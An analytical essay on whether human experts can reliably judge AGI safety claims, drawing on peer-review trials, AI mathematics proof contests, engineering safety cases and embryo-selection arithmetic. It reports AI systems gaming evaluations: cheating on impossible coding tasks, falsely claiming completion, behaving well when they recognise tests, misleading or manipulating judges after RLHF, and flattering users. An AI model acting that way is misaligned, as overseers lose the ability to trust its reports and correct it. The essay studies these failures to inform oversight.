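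In NP, only the "yes" answers are sure to have evidence that is quick to check. If someone claims that no setting of the 100 switches satisfies the list, no known kind of evidence for that claim is always short. A claim that a system is dangerous is like a "yes" answer, since whoever makes it can point to an input on which the system misbehaves. A claim that a system is safe is more like a "no" answer, because it covers all the inputs.

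Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, wants AI systems to look for flaws that people then confirm. If someone points to a line of code and gives an input on which it fails, confirming the bug is much easier than finding it. But this method catches only reported flaws, so a judge who has confirmed every reported bug still doesn't know whether there are others.

Leike lists other exceptions to his principle. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Someone who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick will approve the training code. If a reviewer can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw that its author has hidden. In the last two cases, checking is much harder because someone is trying to fool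 the reviewer.

### Arguments written to win approval

An AI system can produce misleading arguments without intending to deceive. Developers often train models by rewarding outputs that human reviewers approve of. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that training a system to produce alignment proposals that look promising also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

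Another commenter illustrated the worry with invented numbers. Of all possible documents that are 10,000 binary digits long, perhaps 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A system that picks a promising proposal at random then has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking a correct one. The commenter guessed that five years of study by a leading researcher might cut the promising proposals to 2¹⁵⁰, but the chance of picking a correct one would still be only 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a thousand trillion.

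However, nobody picks proposals at random. Human researchers' promising ideas are right far more often than the same count would predict, because researchers are trying to find the truth and not just to persuade. The answer depends on how the training process chooses among promising proposals, which the count doesn't measure. A third participant thought that fooling a reviewer is obviously easier than honest work when the review is short, but that honest work soon becomes the easier way to pass when the review is long and informed critics look for flaws. If so, a judge's reliability depends heavily on how much time and criticism each decision gets.

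The participants also disagreed about cryptography. One felt that good encryption systems are clearly easier to recognise than to invent. Another pointed to AES, a widely used encryption standard, and guessed that designing it took about a tenth of the effort people had already spent learning which attacks a good system must withstand. Still, nobody has proved AES secure. Checking looks easy when a field has already learned what to check for, but alignment research is young and has done much less of this work.

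### Research that experiments can correct

How easy a proposal is to check also depends on the kind of research behind it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it.

Carlsmith uses the term "number go up" for research with a precise score to improve, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Much of the research that makes AI more capable benefits from such scores. In normal science, a biologist can't use a single score to decide whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret it or what to try next. Scientists still have a good record of reaching agreement, which Carlsmith attributes to experiments that test their ideas and formal methods such as mathematical proof. Progress is harder to judge where these are weaker, as in economics, where researchers often can't run controlled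 experiments. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, lacks both experiments and formal methods. Researchers can think and argue about a claim, but they don't get to see the answer afterwards, and their disagreements can last for centuries.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating empirical alignment research because he thinks it resembles normal science. Researchers can test an interpretation with another experiment. Companies also want AI systems that do good biology and physics, so they have a commercial reason to learn how to evaluate such work. And if AI systems could do empirical alignment research as well as top human experts, people could use them to run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation methods, including methods that might help with conceptual work. He admits that these experiments are harder to run in areas like philosophy, where researchers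 have few known answers to test against.

His task is easier than the one a judge of AGI may face, because he considers AI research at the level of the best human experts and not far beyond it, and for most of the argument he sets scheming aside. He doubts that a giant team of average online workers could evaluate new string theory research, even with AI systems debating it in front of them. Human physicists might have the same trouble with superhuman string theory.

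He also accepts that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. So a judge could have excellent experiments and still have to make the final assessment by conceptual reasoning, the method with the weakest record.

Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, make a similar distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria of success, so experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it correctly. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, people rarely misjudge whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exact criteria for it. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically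 flawed. Work that looks crisp can contain many fuzzy judgements. For instance, an AI system that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide what counts as bad, how to stage the scenarios and which results to report.

Leike has become more optimistic about alignment since 2022, but not because of progress on this problem. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that his team devoted much of its 2025 research on scalable oversight (methods for letting a weaker judge supervise a more capable system) to hard fuzzy tasks. It made little progress and doesn't really know why. He hopes to avoid the problem by building an automated researcher that is only about as good as his team, so that they could still read and understand its work. Research would then depend less on fuzzy judgement where progress is measurable, as it is in several areas of alignment. This is a reasonable hope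 for research, but someone would still have to decide whether the measurements show that a system is safe.

### From indirect evidence to a verdict

Bowkis and colleagues examine that decision and conclude that it could go badly wrong even if no AI system is scheming to sabotage it. They expect that AI systems' research on their successors' safety could pass extensive human checks and still produce a confident but false safety assessment.

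Their argument starts from the proxies that researchers measure in place of alignment itself. These include tests of honesty, signals from inside the neural network, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw in order to study it. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of the lies told by a model that researchers trained to lie. A judge still has to decide how well the detector would work on a model that learned to lie without anyone intending it. That decision is a fuzzy judgement, unlike the crisp 95% result, and a mistake in it can ruin an assessment even when every measurement is correct.

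The judge then has to combine many such results, and they may share flaws. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. But all ten may assume the same theory of how language models come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails, and the true risk is much higher. The papers may also share flaws because the AI systems that wrote them share training data, or because their human reviewers share a bias. A shared flaw can also appear suddenly, when a new model gains an ability that several of the papers assumed it lacked.

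A judge who relies on a few key papers has fewer overlaps to worry about, but somebody has to choose those papers. If an AI system chooses them, the judge has to trust its opinion of which papers matter most.

In most fields, errors like these don't last, because later experiments or practical failures expose them. This correction works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't safely rely on it at all, because wrongly accepting a safety claim may be irreversible.

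Many researchers think this is too pessimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* notes that AI development has been more gradual than some people feared, with many successive models to learn from, so fewer researchers now think developers must succeed on the first attempt. Leike makes the same point about improving safeguards one model at a time. The security incidents of 2026 partly support him, since companies found the problems and changed their practices. But developers learn from failures they notice, such as open cheating, and a model that behaves well until it has a real chance to do harm would show them none beforehand. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether serious misalignment would first appear in small failures, which nobody yet knows.

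### Why mistakes in AI research are harder to spot

Human researchers also make many mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that mistakes in AI-produced alignment research will be harder for experts to catch.

Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a reviewer catches nine in ten arithmetic mistakes but only one in ten bad assumptions. A system trained on this reviewer's feedback will learn to avoid arithmetic mistakes long before it learns to avoid bad assumptions. Its work will look better and better, but more and more of its remaining errors will be bad assumptions, which the reviewer rarely catches.

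Reviewers also know roughly how people go wrong, but AI systems may go wrong differently. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI doing research that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. Few human researchers would do this, so few reviewers would think to look for it. Models can also pick up clues to a text's authorship that are too subtle for a reviewer to notice.

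Checking is also harder because AI systems can produce far more research than people can read. Reviewers may hurry, and they have more possible overlaps between papers to track. If AI systems also start to design the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect every project that tries to score well on it. Eventually, a sound argument might use concepts that no reviewer understands, and reviewers would then be unable to distinguish it from an unsound one.

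Some of these errors already appear in current systems. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports from April 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These tasks had no honest solution, so the figures don't show how often the models cheat in ordinary work. But Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, but they worry that this will change as the tasks become harder to check.

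### When the system notices the test

All this evidence is weaker if the system can detect a test. A staged scenario may contain an implausible company name, a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave, or wording typical of published tests. A model that recognises these clues may behave well to hide an aim, or because it has learned what evaluators want to see.

This undermines even random sampling, where 300 straight passes would normally suggest a failure rate below about 1%. Suppose the system recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 or so tests show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, and passing all of them shows only that it fails in less than about 10% of such cases. If it recognises every test, the judge learns nothing from them about that behaviour.

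Developers can reduce the problem. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. The final model was less aware and less misaligned. His team also examined the model's internal activity to estimate how much awareness had distorted the results, and he concluded that it had affected them much less than the real improvement in behaviour had. He added that he couldn't speak for other companies' models. His estimate concerns a model from November 2025, and by September 2026 OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as markedly aware of being evaluated. Researchers can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but that count would miss any suspicion the model doesn't write down.

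### Five tests with a shared flaw

If a system knows it is being tested, several different tests can also fail at once. Suppose a judge has five tests, each of which misses an unsafe system 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all five miss the same system only about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵ = 0.00032).

Now suppose that half of each test's misses come from one shared flaw, such as the system recognising all five as tests. The flaw is present in 10% of cases, and in those cases all five tests miss together. The other misses are independent and almost never coincide, so all five tests miss an unsafe system about 10% of the time. This is roughly 300 times as often as the judge would calculate by assuming independence, even though each test's individual miss rate is unchanged.

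| Number of tests | Unsafe systems that pass them all, independent misses | Unsafe systems that pass them all, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10% |

If 10% of the systems that reach the judge are unsafe and safe systems always pass, a system that passes one test has a 2.2% chance of being unsafe. Passing five independent tests would reduce that to about 1 in 28,000. With the shared flaw, passing all five reduces it only to 1.1%.

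Adding a sixth test with the same flaw would make almost no difference. If the new test lacked that flaw and also missed 20% of unsafe systems, but independently of the other five, the share that gets through would fall from 10% to 2%. Judges should therefore prefer tests that work in different ways, such as staged scenarios and examinations of the network's internal activity, even if the new test is no more accurate than the old ones.

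To do this, they need to know which tests share a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues mention diagrams that safety engineers use to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but engineers can only draw the dependencies they know about. The results won't reveal a shared flaw, because five passes look the same with or without one. Researchers can measure how much the tests' flaws overlap by running all the tests on systems they know are unsafe. For scheming, they mostly have to build those systems themselves, and a system built to scheme may not fail the tests in the same way as one that learned to.

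## How often do unaided experts misjudge hard technical claims?

The 20% miss rates in these examples are invented, but researchers have evidence about experts' mistakes in some other fields, because they planted the errors themselves or the correct answer later became known.

### Errors planted in medical papers

Peer review resembles checking a safety argument because specialists read a claim and its evidence, then advise whether to accept it. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ, a medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found two of the eight on average. No one found more than five, and about one in six found none. Hiding the authors' names or requiring reviewers to sign their reports made little difference.

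In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported a larger trial in which 607 BMJ reviewers received three altered papers in turn. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, each paper contained nine major and five minor errors, and 418 to 522 reviewers examined each one. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

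Reviewers caught on average about 29% of the major errors in the first paper, so about seven in ten missed a typical error. If three reviewers read the paper and their misses were independent, all three would miss such an error 36% of the time (0.71³). The true figure is probably higher, because reviewers tend to miss the same hard errors, much as safety tests can share a flaw.

Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a study assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Schroter and colleagues warned editors especially about errors in a study's context, which a reviewer can't always find by reading the paper closely.

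A reviewer needs to find only one serious error to reject a bad paper, not all nine, so these results are less bad for peer review than they look. They are less reassuring for safety, because a safety argument might be excellent except for one false assumption, and most of these reviewers would have missed a single error of average difficulty.

Training peer reviewers helped a little. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) compared a workshop and a self-taught course with no training. Both trained groups found significantly more major errors afterwards, but six months later the benefit was no longer apparent, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a nonprofit that promotes open peer review. Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

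Reviewers do no better with real errors than with planted ones, which might be unusually hard to spot. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

Judges of an AGI would have some advantages over these reviewers, who mostly read the manuscript in their spare time and could not rerun the study. A company deciding whether to release a model can have a team spend weeks on the question and run new tests. But a scheming system might try to outwit its particular judges, which Godlee and Schroter were not doing to their reviewers when they planted their errors.

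### The same paper before two committees

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS tested whether the result of peer review depends on who does the reviewing by sending 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. The conference accepted about 22.5% of papers that year. Two committees accepting that share at random would have disagreed on about 35% of papers (2 × 0.225 × 0.775), so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

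In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them. Leike cited the resulting 77% agreement in support of checking. The organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would be different if the conference repeated its review with different people.

These experiments measure consistency, because nobody knows which committee was right. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later used citations as a rough measure of a paper's quality. Rejected papers with higher review scores later received more citations, but among accepted papers, scores had almost no correlation with citations. The reviewers could apparently recognise weak papers but couldn't tell which of the better ones would matter.

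*Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* also cites low agreement between reviewers at journals, on grant panels and at conferences other than NeurIPS. Much of that disagreement is presumably about whether work is interesting or important, which a safety judge doesn't have to decide. A better test of how well experts judge truth alone is a field in which claims are either right or wrong.

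### Confident proofs of ten unpublished results

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten problems from their own research and gave the public a week to solve them with AI. They had solved the problems but not published the answers, so no system could have copied them. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the project, noted that a human expert would have to assess each proof.

According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the test's organisers tried publicly available models and got confident proofs of all ten problems. Only two of the proofs were correct, so a reader who trusted the models' confidence would have been wrong about the other eight. A nearly identical proof of one of the two already existed.

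OpenAI tried the problems with an unreleased model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that he and his colleagues believed six of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Within a week, OpenAI lowered this number to at least five in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). It had thought its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

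One withdrawal out of six is too small a sample to give a useful error rate. Still, OpenAI made the mistake even though it employs strong mathematicians, had consulted outside experts, and knew that the answers were about to become public. It corrected the mistake quickly because outsiders could read the whole proof and compare it with a known solution. Nobody can run an equivalent check on the claim that a new model isn't scheming.

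Mathematicians also struggled to agree on how many problems AI had solved. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that Google's Aletheia system appeared to have solved six, but experts disagreed about one of the proofs. In the same article, University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt put the combined total at perhaps eight, including partial solutions. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences gives the total as at least six and adds that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

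Litt described two kinds of error that make this work slow. A model may cite a published result but overstate what it proves, or make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. The organiser Mohammed Abouzaid said that no human who knew what the words meant would have made some of the errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same difficulty in alignment research.

### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

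The organisers controlled the next round much more tightly. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that they ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems, and that the systems had no human help. Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days in June to grade the 39 resulting solutions. Two or three of them graded each solution, without knowing which system had written it.

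Referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions or deserving rejection. The organisers told them to count a borderline error as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without having the correction reviewed. A correct and comprehensible proof could not score below "minor revisions", however badly written. The editors then combined the referees' recommendations into a single decision.

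| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | 1 |

The top two grades counted as a pass, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and at least one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

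The referees mostly agreed. One thought ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 was essentially flawless, while the other wanted minor revisions. They debated whether to reject its solution to problem 8 or only ask for major revisions, because it had a large gap where it presented a claim as known that wasn't in the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time working out how someone might prove it. For problem 10, one referee placed OpenAI's proof between major revisions and rejection. In the editors' summaries, none of these disagreements was about whether a solution should pass.

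The referees agreed much more than the reviewers at NeurIPS, which suggests that specialists can judge a claim fairly consistently when they know the subject, have clear criteria and focus on whether it is correct. But the referees worked in the same building and could ask one another mathematical questions, so their opinions weren't fully independent. They also knew the human solutions, and several compared the AI's work with them. The organisers didn't plant any errors, so the exercise gives no estimate of how often the referees passed a wrong proof.

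The final scores are still open to some dispute. *ProofCouncil* (2026), by that system's developers, reports six passes, as the editors did. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported six or seven, because some answers fell close to a "somewhat murky" threshold. An October press release by First Proof (2026) described ProofCouncil's new score of nine as two more than before, which implies an earlier score of seven.

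### What a non-specialist would have missed

Abouzaid and colleagues report that in the failed proofs, AI systems often worked through the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps. A reader who checked a random sample of lines would find most of them correct but might miss the one step where the proof fails.

On problem 4, for example, OpenAI's model cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The model had invented the theorem, which was essentially the statement it needed to prove. Anyone who opened the paper could have found that the theorem wasn't there, and all three referees caught the error.

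The error in OpenAI's proof for problem 5 was harder to spot, and the editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding it. The problem was to decide whether a certain random process could settle into more than one long-run pattern. The model cited a real result that holds for almost every starting point, but used it as though it held for every one. Closing that gap was the main difficulty of the problem.

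The prompts may have encouraged false claims. OpenAI told ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to work very hard and not to return until it had a complete proof. Some answers from other systems were labelled as partial solutions. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 4 was clearly labelled this way, and the referees found that it made real progress. Such a label saves a judge a lot of work, because the judge can go straight to the missing step.

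In its third round, in October 2026, First Proof introduced negative scores for wrong answers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. The best system answered nine of the ten problems correctly. Anthropic's system left some problems unanswered. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra submitted solutions to all ten despite the penalty; seven were correct and three failed. *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining these results with June's because both the problems and the scoring changed.

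If AI proofs are right more often, a judge who accepts them will be wrong less often, even if the judge's skill stays the same. But the remaining errors may be harder to catch. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) reports that the organiser Lauren Williams thought the problems that no system solved in June tended to be further from the published literature. A referee also has less earlier work to compare a proof with on such problems.

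### More proofs than referees

Reading a proof properly takes a lot of expert time. At the June meeting, 30 people spent two days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of one person's work per solution. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an internal model, and about half were unverified at the time, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). At the same rate, checking 361 manuscripts would take more than 550 days of specialists' work. Long manuscripts would take more, though authors can reduce the work by supplying proofs that a computer can check.

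Experts also make mistakes when they have time and only a short answer to verify. FrontierMath tests AI systems on difficult problems that mathematicians wrote and other mathematicians reviewed. By May 2026, researchers had been citing FrontierMath scores for well over a year. That month, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted review by Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, published in June, addressed errors in 42% of them.

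Mathematics is in most respects an easy case for a judge. A proof is fully written out, its correctness doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, and a mathematician who doubts a step can ask for more detail. If specialists spend a day and a half on twelve pages and still find some steps hard to assess, judges should expect worse results on a safety assessment that runs to several hundred pages and depends on unpublished experiments.

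### Safety arguments in engineering

Engineers have written and reviewed safety cases for decades, for systems such as aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), William Greenwell, John Knight, Michael Holloway and Jacob Pease surveyed fallacies in real safety arguments and combined them with a list from the study of logic. The fallacies include arguing that a hazard doesn't exist because nobody has found evidence of it, and leaving out important evidence. They wrote the list for safety professionals, who know their systems well but often have no training in analysing arguments.

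This research shows that finished safety cases can contain bad reasoning, even though people have usually reviewed them. It doesn't measure what share of fallacies reviewers miss, so it can't be compared directly with the BMJ study, in which reviewers caught two or three errors in nine.

The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod fleet, which the manufacturer BAE Systems completed in 2005, is one example of such a failure. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, including the one that probably caused the fire. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without scrutinising it properly.

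Haddon-Cave thought that almost everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over thirty years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. The physics was well understood, and a careful inspection could have revealed the danger, so cleverer reviewers with the same attitude might have done no better. One crash can't show how often safety cases are wrong, and inquiries rarely examine the ones for aircraft that didn't crash.

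Some engineers have tried to replace a reviewer's overall impression with a calculation that turns confidence in each piece of evidence into confidence in the conclusion. Graydon and Holloway examined these methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They found that supporters usually offered one example with a plausible result instead of testing whether the numbers were trustworthy. When Graydon and Holloway constructed other examples, the methods sometimes gave implausible answers.

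This finding applies quite directly to an overall safety assessment of an AGI. Unlike aircraft engineers, judges of AGI have no records of past failures to compare their estimates with. Expressing a judgement as a number, such as 1%, doesn't make it better calibrated.

### Claims optimised to please the judge

The errors in the BMJ trials were the same for every reader, but an AI system can learn what its judges tend to miss. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human approval.

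Researchers in one study trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write computer programs, then asked people to judge the answers within three to ten minutes. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

The trained models learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. Some of their programs passed the simple tests a human judge would write but failed more thorough ones. The programs also became harder to read. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, and a method for detecting deliberate deception inside a model did not detect this unintended kind.

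Such a change could make safety decisions less reliable. If the judge in the earlier example began to accept 44% of unsafe systems instead of 20%, an increase of 24 points, the unsafe share of accepted systems would rise from 2.3% to 4.9%. The judge would also accept more systems overall and might take that as a sign of progress.

The 2024 models were small by today's standards and the judges had only a few minutes, so the exact percentages don't predict how a team of specialists would do against a current model. The mechanism is more likely to still apply, because it requires only a judge who makes systematic errors and a training process that rewards the model for winning the judge's approval.

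Later research found that a model can learn to mislead only the most susceptible people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with the others. An evaluator who tested such a model as an ordinary user would probably see nothing wrong. Because the users were simulated, the study is better evidence that training can produce this behaviour than of how often it does so in practice.

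A similar but milder case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with them excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Some of the company's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its formal evaluations looked good and the users who tried it liked it. The company later called this decision a mistake.

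In that case the experts had noticed something but couldn't quantify it, and the numbers came largely from people whose approval the model had learned to win. The public then exposed the problem by posting examples of absurd flattery. Users would have had much more trouble noticing a model that was subtly wrong about its own safety, because it would have produced no obvious examples.

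## Could people be made more intelligent in time to judge AGI?

If experts miss this many errors, more intelligent experts might miss fewer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose creating such experts through biological enhancement. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their website If Anyone Builds It, they argue that alignment looks solvable in principle but that nobody is close to solving it. They also think today's researchers aren't intelligent enough for us to treat their confidence in a solution as good evidence that it works.

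Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to alchemy. An alchemist who thought he could turn lead into gold knew something very different from a physicist who can actually do it by knocking particles out of lead atoms. The alchemist could in principle have noticed the difference, but alchemists reliably fooled themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares share Bowkis and colleagues' worry that alignment can't rely on later failures to correct such mistakes, and they think a misaligned superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from them. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page on the site, they write that researchers would have to succeed on the "first critical try", which looks far beyond the abilities of today's researchers.

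Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two more intelligent than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would expect an idea to work only when it did. Such people would still make mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein worked out general relativity mostly by thinking, from very little evidence. However, Einstein published a version of the theory with the wrong equations in 1913 and defended it for about two years before he found the right ones.

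### Why trust enhanced people more than AI?

Yudkowsky and Soares object to handing the alignment problem to AI systems, as many AI researchers would prefer. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its solution was safe. They trust people more because humans come "pre-aligned". A modestly enhanced person would have much the same brain and emotions as everyone else, and other people could usually follow their reasoning. People also have some ability to tell who is kind and who is ruthless.

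Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim the plan would certainly work, and they recommend pursuing other approaches too. They add that enhanced people might reduce the danger even if they didn't solve alignment, by designing better treaties and institutions, or by speeding up medicine and science so much that there would be less reason to build a superintelligence.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification and blogs as tsvibt, makes a broader case in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025). He uses the reversal test, which Bostrom and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006 as a check for bias towards the status quo. If someone opposes raising a quantity, ask whether they would like to lower it. If they oppose that too, they should explain why the present level happens to be the best one. Benson-Tilsen applies the test to the risk of human extinction:

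1. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk.
2. It isn't very plausible that the present level of intelligence is the best one for reducing the risk.
3. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce it.

Benson-Tilsen admits that this isn't really a proof. The first premise is doubtful for AGI, because a slightly less intelligent humanity might not be close to building one. It would be worse at making an AGI safe, but it would have more time to learn. The test also doesn't show how large the benefit of enhancement would be or how soon it would arrive.

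His better argument is that people who only want to build an AGI can fail many times and learn from each failure, while people who want it to be safe may get just one attempt. Safety work therefore depends more on theory and foresight, which he expects greater intelligence to improve. If he is right, extra intelligence helps safety research more than it helps the race to build AGI. But the builders need to succeed only once, so even a smaller boost to their work could be dangerous.

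### How much embryo selection can add

Embryo selection is the only one of these methods that companies already sell for raising intelligence. Parents using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually have several embryos. A laboratory takes a few cells from each, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. The expected gain, compared with choosing at random, is

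expected gain = i(n) × r × σ

Here i(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos is expected to be above their average, which is about 1.54 for ten embryos. The accuracy r is the correlation between the score and the trait among siblings, and σ is the trait's standard deviation among siblings.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) calculates the IQ gain from embryo selection in an ideal case. It assumes a spread of 7.5 IQ points among siblings, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on the paper. With a perfect predictor, choosing the best of ten embryos gains about 11.5 points (1.54 × 1 × 7.5).

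Real predictors are much less accurate. Many polygenic scores partly measure social circumstances, because people who are genetically alike also tend to live in similar places and have similar incomes. Embryos from the same parents would share most of those circumstances, so a score helps to choose between them only if it also predicts differences between siblings. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev wrote that the best IQ score then available explained 4.9% of the variance. He estimated that even an optimal score of this kind couldn't explain more than 14% within families.

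The correlation r is the square root of the share of variance explained, so Gusev's ceiling of 14% gives an r of 0.37. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population and about 10.6 (15 × √0.5) among siblings, if half of the variance lies within families. The gain for the best of ten is then 1.54 × 0.37 × 10.6, or about 6 points, which matches Gusev's simulation.

The company Nucleus Genomics claims a better score. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that Nucleus's September 2026 model explains about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings. The table shows the expected gain in IQ points at each level of accuracy.

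| Embryos | i(n) | 4.9% of variance (earlier score) | 14% (Gusev's ceiling) | 19% (Nucleus's claim) | Ideal predictor, 7.5-point spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 18.8 |

Nucleus claims that its score explains more of the variance than Gusev thought any such score could. But Nucleus adjusted its figure for the unreliability of the short reasoning test it used, which could explain the whole difference. A score that explains 14% of the variance in test results would explain about 19% of the variance in underlying ability if the test's reliability were 0.74. Nucleus and Gusev therefore disagree by only about a point on what the best of ten embryos could gain, though Nucleus claims to have already achieved what Gusev treats as a limit.

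Parents often gain less than this. A typical IVF cycle yields about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent researcher Gwern calculated that using a 2016 score to choose among ten embryos could in theory add about 3 points. When he included the losses seen in two groups of real IVF patients, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Better scores would raise these figures but would not prevent the losses.

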